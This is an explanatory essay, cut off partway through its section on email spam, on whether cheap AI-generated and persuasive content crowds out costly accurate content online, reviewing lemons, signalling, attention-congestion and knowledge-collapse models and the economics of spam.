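# When Cheap Persuasive Content Crowds Out Costly Accurate Content Online

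## What does it mean for cheap content to crowd out accurate content?

The information commons is the shared stock of publicly accessible information that people search, read and build on, such as encyclopedia articles, news reports, health advice and forum answers. Most of it is free to read, and almost anyone can add to it. Crowding out is an economist's term for one thing displacing another that needs the same room or money. People who fear that cheap content is crowding out accurate content online think that text nobody checked may displace text that somebody did, because producing text has become almost free and finding out what is true has not. Email spam and mass-produced web pages raised the same fear in earlier decades. Language models, the AI systems that write text on request, have revived it by making text so much cheaper to produce.

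### The cost gap

In December 2008 the News and Observer, a North Carolina newspaper, ran ten articles on the state's probation system, reporting that courts convicted 580 people on probation of killing someone between 2000 and 2008. The work took six months, and the economist James Hamilton estimates that it cost $216,500 (*Book aims to pin down economic return on investigative reporting*, an interview in the Columbia Journalism Review, 2017). In the journalism magazine Nieman Reports, Hamilton estimates that a Washington Post series on police shootings cost $487,000, for about eight months' work by at least nine people.

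Hamilton's own summary is that "it is always cheaper to repeat a story than to find one". The words alone cost little to generate. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, from September 2026, lists prices from $0.50 to $50 per million tokens of output, depending on the model. (A token is a word or part of one; a thousand English words come to roughly 1,300 tokens.) A thousand-word article therefore costs less than a tenth of a cent from the cheapest of these models and six or seven cents from the most expensive, not counting the prompt and any hidden reasoning. The budget for the ten probation articles would buy more than three million articles at the higher price, but none of them would contain a fact about North Carolina's probation system that someone had not already found.

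Economists separate fixed cost, which a producer pays once however many people read the work, from marginal cost, the cost of producing or sending one more item. News has a large fixed cost and a tiny marginal one, as Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017) point out in *The Production of Information in an Online World*. Competition pushes prices towards marginal cost, which is close to zero for anything that rivals can copy. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) concludes that markets left to themselves give too little reason to produce new information. Cagé and colleagues found that rivals copy quickly. In French online news in 2013, a quarter of stories reappeared on another outlet's site in under four minutes.

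Fabricating a story avoids the cost of finding out what is true. In *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, Allcott and Gentzkow (2017) define producers of fake news as firms that invest nothing in accuracy and do not try to build a long-term reputation. These firms still had to pay for writing. The owner of Disinfomedia, an American company with many fake news sites, claimed to employ 20 to 25 writers. Language models remove most of that cost, so producing a new article is now almost as cheap as copying an old one.

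The size of the cost gap, and whether it will stay wide, are less certain than its existence. In *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) express the gap as θ, the cost of producing untruthful information relative to truthful information. They assume that θ lies between 0 and 1 but do not measure it. In *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, Zhang and Zhang (2025) assume that AI replaces human labour in low-quality work but only assists it in high-quality work, so cheaper AI widens the gap. That is plausible for a reporter who has to win a source's confidence, but less obviously true of an investigation that consists mostly of reading court records. Hamilton was hopeful in 2017 that data and algorithms would make stories cheaper to discover.

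### Who bears the cost

An externality is a harm or loss that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it and are not compensated. Someone who posts a false page about a medicine pays for the hosting, but a reader who takes the wrong dose and a pharmacist who spends the afternoon correcting the page's claims both lose more than the poster spends.

Accurate reporting, by contrast, benefits people who don't pay for it. Hamilton estimates that each dollar spent on the probation series produced $287 in net policy benefits in the first full year of reforms, though only 6 percent of the state's households paid for the printed paper. Such estimates credit the reporting with the reforms and put a price on a life ($9.2 million in the police-shootings estimate), so the exact ratio deserves little weight, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. Producers of false text bear only part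 of the harm it causes, and producers of accurate text collect only part of its benefit, so the market favors false text even before any crowding out begins.

How much of other people's attention a cheap item takes up also depends on how it reaches them. Email arrives unasked ("push"), so recipients have to at least glance at each junk message, even if they then bin it. A web page appears only when someone looks for it ("pull"), so pages that no search engine lists take up no attention. Social media feeds are in between, since people choose to open the feed but the platform chooses what is in it. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand "AI slop" (the dismissive name for mass-produced AI content), cites a Facebook vice president's statement that the company treats slop the same as human-made content. Facebook's recommendation system responds to a like or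 a share by showing more of the same, so users have to do the sorting.

### How the information commons differs from a pasture

The word "commons" evokes a theory about the overuse of shared resources. In the 1950s the economists H. Scott Gordon and Anthony Scott showed that fishers who share a fishery without limits will take more than the stock can sustain, because each ignores how their catch affects everyone else's. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin made the same argument about a pasture and called it the tragedy of the commons. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) cites the writer Erik Hoel, who applies Hardin's phrase to AI pollution of the web.

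The analogy between a knowledge commons and a natural one, such as a fishery, is imperfect. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and how hard it is to keep people out. It is hard to keep people out of a fishery, and the fish can run out. It is just as hard to keep people from using common knowledge, but their use doesn't leave less for others. Many people can likewise read a digital copy at once, while a printed book has to pass from hand to hand. Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, accepts the analogy but insists that the two kinds of commons differ fundamentally.

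Pollock is surely right about text itself, since reading a page doesn't use it up. But readers' attention and trust can run out. Time spent on one page can't be spent on another. Trust wears down more slowly; Zhang and Zhang model it as a stock that shrinks as people see more low-quality content. The damage to an information commons therefore comes from what people add, as with pollution, rather than from what they take out, as with overfishing. This pollution began before language models. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023) describes Scots-language content on Wikipedia that turned out to be patently wrong, and notes that bots had produced most of the site's Cebuano and Swedish articles. Cleaning up has the same weakness as reporting. As Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet note, a fact-check benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so too few people pay.

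Hardin's tragedy is also less inevitable than it sounds. Hess and Ostrom criticize Hardin for writing as if every shared pasture were open to everyone. Many real pastures had a defined membership, limits on use and penalties for breaking the rules, and they lasted. Anyone can publish on the open web, but an online encyclopedia or a moderated forum can set rules about what people can add.

### Crowding out in supply, in attention and in funding

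Cheap content can crowd out accurate content in supply, attention or funding. Crowding out in supply means that cheap content becomes a larger share of what people publish. Crowding out in attention means that it takes reading time, or places in search results, that accurate content would have had. Crowding out in funding means that it causes producers of accurate content to lose income or contributors, and so produce less. These often occur together, but they need not.

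In a hypothetical town, one small newspaper covers the water supply. Its website has 99 accurate articles about it. The only other page about the town's water is false, and nobody reads it. Local shops pay the paper for a year's advertising in advance, equivalent to $20,000 a month. Three different things might then happen.

In one version, somebody generates a million pages about the town's water, but no search engine shows them. The paper's share of the pages collapses and nothing else changes. In another, the owner of the old false page gets it to the top of the search results, where it takes half the readers. No one has published anything new, and the shops have already paid, so the paper's income holds until their advertising contracts come up for renewal. In the last version, the web fills with machine-written quizzes, and the townspeople spend their free evenings on them instead of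 watching television. Nobody reads less about water. But the quiz sites sell advertising so cheaply that the shops will now pay the paper only half as much, and it lays off one of its two reporters.

| Invented example | Accurate share of pages on the town's water | Accurate share of readings | Paper's monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 99% | 100% | $20,000 |
| A million unread pages | 0.01% | 100% | $20,000 |
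| Old false page tops the search results | 99% | 50% | $20,000 |
| Quiz sites undercut the advertising price | 99% | 100% | $10,000 |

Zhang and Zhang build the difference between volume and exposure into their measure of pollution. Let L and H be the amounts of low- and high-quality content, a and b the prominence that a platform gives to each, and m the strength of its moderation, from 0 to 1. Their pollution density is

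a(1 − m)L / [bH + a(1 − m)L].

For the million unread pages a is zero, and so is the pollution, however large L grows.

Real data show the same gap between what is published and what is read. Cagé and colleagues collected 2.5 million documents from the main French news media and used software to find passages that outlets had copied from one another. Only about a third of the content was original, yet they estimate that it drew between 45 and 61 percent of the reading. Copied content therefore made up a larger share of what was published than of what was read. However, they inferred readership partly from shares on social media, and original content is not necessarily accurate.

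In practice, attention and funding are the most closely linked of the three. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) observes that advertising, clicks and even subscriptions all turn human attention into money. That money has paid for journalism, research and open reference works for three decades. In the invented town, the false page at the top of the search results will probably cause a funding problem when the shops' renewals come due.

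### Persuasive, inaccurate, low-quality and AI-generated

Arguments about this subject often slide between four descriptions of a text. Persuasive text changes what readers believe or do. Inaccurate text gets the facts wrong. Low-quality text gives the reader little for the time it takes. AI-generated text comes from a language model. Any of the four can hold alone:

- **Persuasive only.** The Washington Post's series on police shootings was accurate, expensive and human, and the police chief tightened the rules on firing at people in cars.
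- **Inaccurate only.** A careful clerk compiles a useful tide table and gets one figure wrong.
- **Low-quality only.** A freelance writer spends 800 correct words on how to boil an egg.
- **AI-generated only.** A model turns a weather station's readings into a correct and useful daily bulletin.

Whether content is AI-generated, persuasive or accurate matters less than how these properties combine. Suppose a clinic has a model draft a letter urging older patients to get a flu vaccination, and a nurse confirms every figure. The letter is AI-generated, persuasive and accurate, and probably nobody would call it pollution. People also wrote falsehoods long before AI. In 1835, the New York Sun falsely reported life on the moon. Allcott and Gentzkow describe teenagers in Veles, Macedonia, who earned tens of thousands of dollars from invented stories about the 2016 US election, some favouring Donald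 Trump and others Hillary Clinton. Another site's false report that the Pope had endorsed Trump was shared more than a million times on Facebook.

Slop, as usually understood, does not have to be false. In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) list three typical features: it looks competent but has little substance, it takes far less effort than the same thing would without AI, and it is suited to mass production. They also object to treating slop purely as something that crowds out legitimate content. They argue that people want more specialised material than human writers can afford to make for tiny audiences, and that cheap production fills the gap. This is a good point about entertainment, so a growing share of cheap content may leave some readers better off. It is less convincing when readers want a fact and cannot tell a checked page from an unchecked one.

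Economic models tend to blur the distinctions between accuracy, usefulness and ease of production. Zhang and Zhang define high-quality content as accurate, useful and complex to produce, and low-quality content as possibly false, harmful and simple to produce. A correct weather bulletin fits neither definition because it is useful but nearly free to produce.

### What would count as degradation

The information commons has measurably worsened if search results or people's beliefs have become less accurate, claims have become harder to check, or fewer original reports are being published. A rising number of machine-written pages does not by itself show that it has worsened.

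Crowding out is simplest to test for in search results. A researcher can list questions with settled answers, run the same searches every year and grade the top ten results.

Beliefs are harder to measure because memory is unreliable. After the 2016 election, Allcott and Gentzkow showed 1,200 Americans a set of headlines. About 15 percent recalled seeing the fake ones, but about 14 percent also recalled "placebo" headlines that the researchers had invented and that had never circulated, so nearly all of the apparent exposure was false recall. A test of beliefs also has to include true statements. Otherwise a reader who disbelieves everything would seem well informed, and growing scepticism of legitimate outlets is one of the harms that Allcott and Gentzkow expect from fake news.

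People's beliefs can stay accurate even as claims become harder to check, if people do the extra work. That work may fall on readers or on volunteers; *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) describes a rapidly growing need for moderation on the platforms that host shared knowledge. The burden is best measured by the time or money it takes to verify a given claim to a given standard. The amount of checking people do is a poor substitute, because they may check less when sources are reliable or when they have given up. Users and producers of news also respond to each other. In a model by the economists Cisternas and Vásquez, where users decide whether to verify news and producers decide whether to fake it, making verification easier can have unintended effects.

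The count of original reports matters because information goes stale. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, the stock of truthful information, Q, changes at a rate equal to the flow of new truthful information minus δQ, where δ is the rate at which old information loses its value. If new reporting falls below δQ, the stock shrinks even if nobody publishes anything false. One could count original reports with the method Cagé and colleagues used, which is to group articles by the event they cover, find which outlet published first, and measure how much of each later article is new. However, their software detected only word-for-word copying. A language model can reword an article for a fraction of a cent, so anyone using the same method today would count many copies as originals.

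## When do economic models predict that cheap content will win?

In the main economic models, cheap production lets bad content drive out good only if readers also have some weakness that favors the bad content. They may be unable to tell accurate articles from cheap ones, and so refuse to pay extra for accuracy. They may run out of attention before they reach the accurate ones. Or AI may answer their questions so well that they stop finding things out for themselves, and the knowledge behind the answers becomes outdated. These can all happen at once, but they rest on different assumptions, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

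### Hidden quality

George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* is about used cars. Sellers know whether their car is a bad one (a "lemon") and buyers do not, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. That is too little for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and more owners of better cars decide not to sell. Economists call this adverse selection.

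The same arithmetic works for articles. Suppose an accurate article costs 10 to produce and is worth 15 to a reader, while a cheap one costs 1 and is worth 3. If readers cannot tell them apart, the most they will pay is the average worth. With s as the accurate share of articles, that is

15s + 3(1 − s) = 3 + 12s.

Accurate publishers cover their costs only if the price, 3 + 12s, is at least 10, so the share of accurate articles, s, has to be at least 7/12, or about 58 percent. If half the articles are accurate, readers pay 9 and accurate publishers lose 1 on each article. Some give up, which lowers s and the price, and then more give up, until only cheap articles remain, at a price of 3. Readers would have paid 12 for an accurate article and publishers would have accepted that price, but no publisher could prove that its article was accurate.

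AI changes the outcome by letting more cheap articles enter the market. Cutting the cost of a cheap article from 1 to 0.01 changes neither what readers will pay nor the 7/12 threshold. At the threshold, an article sells for 10, so accurate publishers just break even while cheap ones make 9. Making more cheap articles was already very profitable, and the main limit was how many people were available to write them. Language models remove that limit, so s falls. Akerlof's car market has no equivalent because nobody deliberately builds defective cars.

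Readers are not helpless, of course. Suppose they spot a fraction d of the cheap articles and discard them before paying. The accurate share of what is left is

s / [s + (1 − s)(1 − d)].

With s = 0.3, this exceeds 7/12 once d reaches about 0.7. Accurate publishers can therefore survive in a market where 70 percent of articles are cheap if readers catch about seven in ten of the cheap ones. But the required catch rate rises quickly as the share of cheap articles grows.

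| Accurate share of articles | Share of cheap articles readers must catch |
|---|---|
| 50% | 29% |
| 30% | 69% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 99.3% |

Readers can also reject accurate articles by mistake. If they reject one in ten, accurate publishers sell less and need a higher price on the rest. At s = 0.3, readers then have to catch about 82 percent of the cheap articles instead of 69 percent.

The lemons model's weakest premise is that readers never learn. Akerlof suggested brand names, guarantees and licences as remedies, and all of them depend on buyers remembering or checking who sold them what. The model fits a stranger's page found once through a search engine much better than a newspaper read every morning. It also assumes that readers pay for each article. Most of the web is free to read, so readers give publishers clicks and return visits instead of money, and accurate publishers suffer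 only if disappointed readers click less.

### Costly signals and the cover letter

Good producers can also try to prove their quality. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that a signal of quality is convincing when it would be too expensive for low-quality producers to send. In the example above, suppose publishers can attach evidence, such as recordings of interviews, and readers will pay 15 for an article with evidence and 3 for one without. A cheap publisher gains 12 by faking the evidence, so the signal works only if faking costs at least 12. Accurate publishers have a margin of 5, so real evidence must cost them at most 5. If a new tool cuts the cost of faking to 1, every cheap publisher attaches fake evidence, and readers go back to paying for average quality.

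Something similar has happened to cover letters. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers bid with a price and a short letter. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to grade about 1.6 million of the letters on how closely each responded to the particular job. Letters that were nearly identical to one the same worker had sent with another application got no credit for tailoring. They compared letters from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

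Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. By the spring of 2024, it helped only as much as a $14.85 cut. Scores had also spread out by then, so a standard deviation covered more points. The value of each additional point fell from roughly $9 to $3.

Galdin and Silbert also show why employers had cared about tailored letters. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored letters and were more likely to finish the job well. After ChatGPT's release, hired workers' letters no longer predicted whether they would complete the job successfully. Among letters written with the site's own AI tool, those that took more time even tended to get lower scores.

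To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT, then simulated it with letters that carried no information. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth by ability 19 percent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Wages fall by 5 percent, but the combined gains of workers and employers fall by only 1 percent. In the real market, the share of jobs that ended in a hire fell only slightly, to 97 percent of its earlier level.

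The result is mild partly because able freelancers are not much more expensive than the rest. Galdin and Silbert estimate a correlation of 0.19 between workers' ability and their cost of doing the job. The lemons problem is severe when quality is expensive, and in the invented market for articles, accuracy multiplies the cost by ten. The cost gap is even larger in real reporting, so a market for articles is probably more exposed to the problem than a market for coders.

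Employers also adapted. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million applications from the same website around the April 2023 launch of its AI letter-writer. The tool helped workers who had written poorly tailored letters more than those who already wrote good ones, which narrowed the differences that employers had relied on. The correlation between tailoring and employer replies fell by 52 percent, while the correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores rose by 22 percent. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages.

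Reputation may be a poor substitute for the letter. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything an employer could observe about a worker apart from the letter and the bid, including reputation, explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ability. Relying on reputation also favours established workers over newcomers, however good the newcomers are. It would presumably put a careful but unknown new website at the same disadvantage.

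Other experiments found effects in the same direction. Columbia Business School reports that in research by Bo Cowgill and colleagues, generative AI made evaluators 4 to 9 percent worse at telling skilled candidates from less-qualified ones. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on high-quality human-written letters. Human writing can therefore become a signal itself, if recruiters can recognise it.

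### Limited attention

Even a reader who can judge every article perfectly has to open it first. Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, starts from this limit. When messages become cheaper to send, senders send more than receivers can read. Each extra message makes the others less likely to be read, but senders don't take this into account. Van Zandt's remedy is to make sending more expensive, which shifts screening from receivers, who have to read a message to learn what is in it, to senders, who already know.

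Charging for each message can leave the senders better off, even if they get none of the money back. In a simple example, there are ten firms and ten customers, and each firm has a different customer who really wants its product. A message is worth 10 to the firm if that customer reads it and 1 if anybody else does. Each customer reads one message a day, picked at random. If sending is free, every firm writes to everyone, so each message has a one-in-ten chance of being read and each firm earns 10 × 0.1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. If there is a charge of 2 per message, writing to the wrong customer costs more than it can earn. Each firm then writes only to the right customer, who is sure to read the message, and earns 10 − 2 = 8.

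The example works because messages worth more to the sender are also worth more to the reader, which may not hold in other cases. A charge screens out messages that earn the sender little, and accurate messages often earn little. A fraudster who expects to make 50 from each victim will pay the charge more readily than any of the ten firms, and a charity with an accurate health leaflet may not pay it at all.

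Anderson and de Palma (2009), in *Information congestion*, take a similar view of junk mail, spam and telemarketing. People decide how much of their mail to open based on what the average message is worth to them. The number of messages sent, however, depends on the last sender who still profits from sending one more. When sending gets cheaper, messages that were not worth sending before become profitable. If these are also worth less to recipients, the average value falls and people open less of everything, including the good messages. Akerlof's model has the same spiral, except that price falls instead of attention. Anderson and de Palma conclude that raising transmission costs can increase the average value and get more messages read, but that a market may also send too few messages, or the wrong ones.

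The freelancing data show congestion. The average job in Galdin and Silbert's sample drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Employers looked at more of them, about 17 per job instead of 12, but the share they looked at fell by 14 percentage points.

In the model in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2013), competition between suppliers of information can leave a decision-maker knowing less, even without false messages, because together the suppliers provide more than the person can take in.

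These models describe messages that arrive unasked. On the open web, where readers look for what they want, congestion depends on how much effort it takes to find it. Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity*, make that effort the centre of their model. Producers choose between good content, which costs them something, and poor content, which is free to make. They earn the same amount per view either way. Readers have time for a fraction σ of the m items on offer, and choose between picking items at random and paying a search cost c to pick out the good ones. Let g be how much more a reader gets from a good item than from a poor one. Good content always dies out if

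mσ(1 − σ)g < c.

The left-hand side is the most a reader can gain by being choosy. This gain is largest when there are just enough good items to fill the reader's time. With fewer, the choosy reader runs out of good items, and with more, a random pick does nearly as well. In one simulation, m is 20, σ is 0.5 and g is 1, so a reader can gain at most 5 by being choosy. The search cost is 10, so readers stop searching, and producers then have no reason to make an effort. When g is 3 and the search cost is 2, a reader can gain up to 15, and good and poor content coexist.

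The model's most useful result is that the condition does not depend on what producers earn per view. If good content is too hard to find, paying more per view will not save it, because poor content earns the same rate. The model is an odd account of a flood, though. Chujyo and colleagues fix the number of items and let readers view a set fraction of them, so a reader offered twice as many items views twice as many. If reading time stays fixed, a larger m does not by itself make the condition worse. A flood of cheap pages does harm only if it makes good content harder to find, and nothing in the model determines when that would happen.

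### The pollution term

Zhang and Zhang quantify that harm in two models and reach the most direct conclusion that cheap AI content makes society worse off. In their 2025 model, a fall in the cost of AI raises the supply of low-quality content, increases pollution and lowers welfare, the combined benefit to everyone in the market. They define low-quality content as harmful and assume that AI lowers its cost the most. These assumptions nearly guarantee that cheaper AI brings more harm, though they leave open how large that harm is relative to the savings.

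The threshold appears a year later. In Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, a reader who buys an article of quality q at price p gets

θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD),

where θ is how much that reader cares about quality, D is the volume of AI content, η is a scaling factor and β is how much the volume bothers readers. Every reader pays this last term, the pollution penalty, including those who read only human work. Zhang and Zhang prove that there is some value of β above which cheaper AI lowers total welfare even though it also lowers prices.

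Whether cheap AI helps or harms a reader in the model depends heavily on β. Suppose cheap AI lowers the price of an article by 0.5 and raises D from 0 to 1, with η set to 1. The penalty is β × ln 2, or about 0.69β, so a reader of that article gains overall if β is below 0.72 and loses if it is above. If β is zero, the reader gets the lower price with no penalty. The model therefore implies that cheap content is harmful if readers mind it enough, but it doesn't estimate how much they mind it.

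Zhang and Zhang set β to 2.0 rather than measuring it, and describe the value as "calibrated to produce Inverted-U welfare", meaning welfare that first rises and then falls as AI content grows. Even with that value, welfare in their baseline comparison is 261 percent higher after AI arrives than before, mainly because 48 percent of consumers buy something, up from 14 percent. Total welfare falls only in the runs where they raise β further.

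In Zhang and Zhang's simulation of human creators, about 18 percent of the creators survive the arrival of AI, after a period in which nearly all of them drop out. This survival rate is not a forecast, because Zhang and Zhang searched for settings in which some creators survive and some do not.

The penalty may still be real. Researchers could estimate something like β by timing how long people take to find a correct answer as the amount of machine-written text around it grows. β would probably be much lower on a search engine that hides most junk pages than in a feed that shows them.

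### Too little new knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents the most worrying of these models. In it, knowledge declines because the AI gives good, accurate advice, even though nobody publishes anything false or mediocre.

The model separates general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as this patient's symptoms. A doctor needs both, because knowing the symptoms is useless without understanding the disease. People learn about their own case through effort they would rather avoid, and that effort also adds a little to what everyone knows. For example, a programmer who tracks down a strange bug to fix their own program may also leave an explanation that helps others. People ignore this benefit to others when they decide how much effort to make.

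General knowledge also goes out of date. Let X be the stock of it, measured as the precision with which people know the current state of the world. The next generation's stock, X′, is given by

1/X′ = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²,

where e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. Effort adds to the stock and change wears it away.

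In this model, AI then gives people advice about their own case, such as a diagnosis for a patient or a portfolio for a saver. People had been making an effort mostly to get this kind of information, so they now make less. Each person is better off at first. But less effort leaves the next generation with less general knowledge, which makes studying one's own case even less worthwhile, so effort drops again.

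Whether this spiral continues until knowledge disappears depends on how sharply effort responds to its reward. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the threshold is an elasticity of 4, meaning that effort falls by 4 percent when the reward falls by 1 percent. When the stock of knowledge, X, is close to zero, the effort needed to keep it steady shrinks in proportion to X². The reward for effort shrinks with the square root of X, so with an elasticity of ε, actual effort shrinks in proportion to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, actual effort shrinks faster than the effort needed, and a small stock of knowledge falls toward zero.

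Below 4, the stock of knowledge settles at a positive level. More accurate AI lowers that level but does not bring it to zero. Above 4, a society that starts with enough knowledge can keep it as long as AI accuracy stays below a critical value. Past that value, knowledge falls to zero from any starting point. Moderately accurate AI may raise long-run welfare, but very accurate AI lowers it.

An elasticity of 4 is high, since a 10 percent cut in the reward would reduce effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that effort is less elastic where institutions require a minimum level of effort, as medical training does, which would probably keep doctors out of the trap. Volunteers who answer strangers' questions online can stop whenever they like, so they seem more likely to fall into it.

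The weakest premise is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that AI helps scientists design new proteins, which is hard to reconcile with that premise. In an extension, they let AI produce general knowledge without human effort. Knowledge then no longer falls to zero, though it can still get stuck at a low level if AI's contribution is an imperfect substitute for people's. The model also relies heavily on the assumption that knowledge of a case is worthless without general knowledge, but a patient can follow a correct prescription without knowing any biology.

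### The case for a floor

An older argument supports the opposite conclusion. In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz asked what would happen if share prices already reflected everything there was to know. Nobody would pay for research, since it could not earn them anything, but then prices would have no research to reflect. So prices must always leave some reward for doing research.

Li (2024), in *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?*, applies this to content. People can create something themselves, at a cost C, and get a benefit R. Or they can use AI at a lower cost c and get a benefit r, which grows with λ, here the share of people who still create. If nobody creates, the AI has nothing to learn from and r is zero. The market settles where both choices pay equally:

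R − C = r(λ) − c.

With the figures from the lemons example (R = 15, C = 10, c = 1) and r equal to 15λ, the human share, λ, is 40 percent. If AI becomes free, λ falls to 33 percent, but no further. Li says that cheaper AI raises the human share, but the equation implies that it lowers it. Li's main conclusion still holds. AI cannot take over completely, because it gets worse as people stop creating, which makes creating the better option again.

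Li's conclusion depends heavily on the weak premise that creators make things for their own use and sell nothing, so they keep the whole benefit. That fits a trader who investigates a company and then buys its shares, but not a newspaper, whose rivals can copy a story within minutes. If creators in the example keep less than two-thirds of the 15, they cannot cover their cost of 10, and the floor no longer holds. Li also assumes that AI can only recombine what people have already made, and accepts that the conclusion may change once models learn directly from the physical world. For example, a system that reads court filings or instrument readings as they come in does not have to wait for a human to write them up.

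Li's model and the knowledge-collapse model of Acemoglu and colleagues differ on what happens when fresh knowledge becomes scarce. In Li's model, finding more becomes relatively more attractive because the AI alternative has got worse, whereas in the knowledge-collapse model it becomes less attractive because people have less to build on. Each can be true of different subjects. A reporter with the only account of a council meeting has something valuable because nobody else was there, while a student trying to work in a field with out-of-date textbooks has less to build on. Even where Li is right, there may be some creators but too few to replace the knowledge that goes out of date.

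*Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) models a contest in which creators win attention in proportion to how much competitive content they make, and the AI's output depends on the total that humans have made. When the AI is a separate competitor, the contest has a single stable outcome under fairly mild conditions, and human work does not disappear. When creators can switch to AI themselves, those with the highest costs switch first. In the simulations, a stronger AI reduces total human output, but the efficient creators who remain each produce more and do better than before. If the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, nearly all of them switch.

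Yao and colleagues present this as encouraging, and it may be for the video and social media creators they have in mind. But their measure of content combines quality and quantity and leaves out accuracy. An "efficient" creator wins attention with little effort, so an investigative reporter who spends six months on ten articles is very inefficient. On this reading, the model implies that accurate producers would be among the first to leave, and a stable outcome that includes human creators could still include very little reporting.

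### Telling the mechanisms apart

All three mechanisms can reduce the number of accurate articles, so counting articles will not distinguish between the mechanisms. They differ in where the losses should be worst and in what would reverse them.

| | Hidden quality | Limited attention | Too little new knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate producers lose most where | readers do not know the publisher and cannot check the claim | the volume of competing material grows fastest | AI answers are most accurate |
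| A reliable quality label | restores demand for accurate work | helps if it sorts items before people open them | changes little |
| Removing most cheap pages | helps, because the average improves | helps, because searching gets easier | changes little |

The quality of AI answers is the most telling of these. If hidden quality or congestion is the problem, accurate producers should suffer most where AI text is plentiful and poor. If AI is replacing the effort of finding things out, they should suffer most where its answers are good, even on subjects with little junk. Readers who recognise a publisher's name don't face a lemons problem, so if trusted and unknown publishers lose readers at the same rate, hidden quality is unlikely to be the main cause.

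What the surviving producers write about also matters. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*, predict that once AI summaries are reliable enough to draw readers away, publishers will put less into information that everyone values, such as whether a product is safe, and more into what appeals to their remaining audience. A researcher who counted only broadly useful articles would see a decline and might mistake this change of subject for knowledge collapse.

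A temporary block on AI assistants in one country would be a cleaner test. The cheap pages already on the web would remain, so a reader's chance of meeting one and an accurate publisher's odds of competing with them would barely change. But people would have to find things out for themselves again. If they began asking and answering more questions on public forums within weeks, that would suggest AI had been replacing that effort.

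## How did email survive spam, and at what cost?

Spam is bulk email sent to people who did not ask for it. *Spam* (Eaton, MacDonald and Meriluoto, 2008) cites estimates that spam made up about 7 percent of all email in 2001, half in 2003 and as much as 90 percent in 2007. Unwanted content has rarely made up a larger share of a medium's supply. People still kept using email, mainly because mail providers learned to stop most of the spam before anyone saw it.

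### Why spam paid

A bulk mailing makes money when the profit per sale, multiplied by the share of messages that lead to a sale, exceeds the cost of sending one message. The share that just covers the cost is the break-even conversion rate. *The Economics of Spam* (2012), by Justin Rao and David Reiley, uses this rate to compare spam with other advertising. The paper assumes a profit of $50 per sale and puts the price of sending spam through a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely, at $0.03 per thousand messages. At that price, a spammer breaks even with one sale in about 1.7 million messages.

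Sending a letter costs thousands of times more than sending a spam email. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) gives prices of $250 to $1,000 per thousand letters and just under $80 per million spam emails from a hired sender. The table applies the $50 profit to these prices. Its telephone and display prices are round figures for illustration.

| Medium | Cost per thousand messages | Sales needed to break even |
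|---|---|---|
| Post | $250 to $1,000 | 1 in 200 to 1 in 50 |
| Telephone (illustrative) | $500 | 1 in 100 |
| Online display advertising (illustrative) | $2 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Spam from a hired sender | $0.08 | 1 in 625,000 |
| Spam through a botnet | $0.03 | 1 in 1.7 million |

Kanich and colleagues infiltrated a botnet called Storm to find out how many people buy from spam. Storm's operators ran a few master servers, which sent instructions through intermediate machines to the infected computers that sent the spam. The researchers let Storm infect eight of their own machines and use them as intermediaries. As the instructions passed through, the researchers replaced links to an online pharmacy with links to a harmless copy they had built. Storm would have sent the same messages to the same people anyway. The copy returned an error page at checkout, so the study's "sales" are attempted purchases.

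Over 26 days in the spring of 2008, these machines relayed orders for about 348 million pharmacy emails. Receiving mail servers accepted roughly a quarter of them. Only 10,522 people visited the site and 28 tried to buy something, 27 of them a "male-enhancement" product. That is one attempted purchase per 12.4 million emails, and all 28 would have totaled $2,731.88. With so few purchases, chance alone could have put the number anywhere from about 19 to 40, and Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their rate to other spam.

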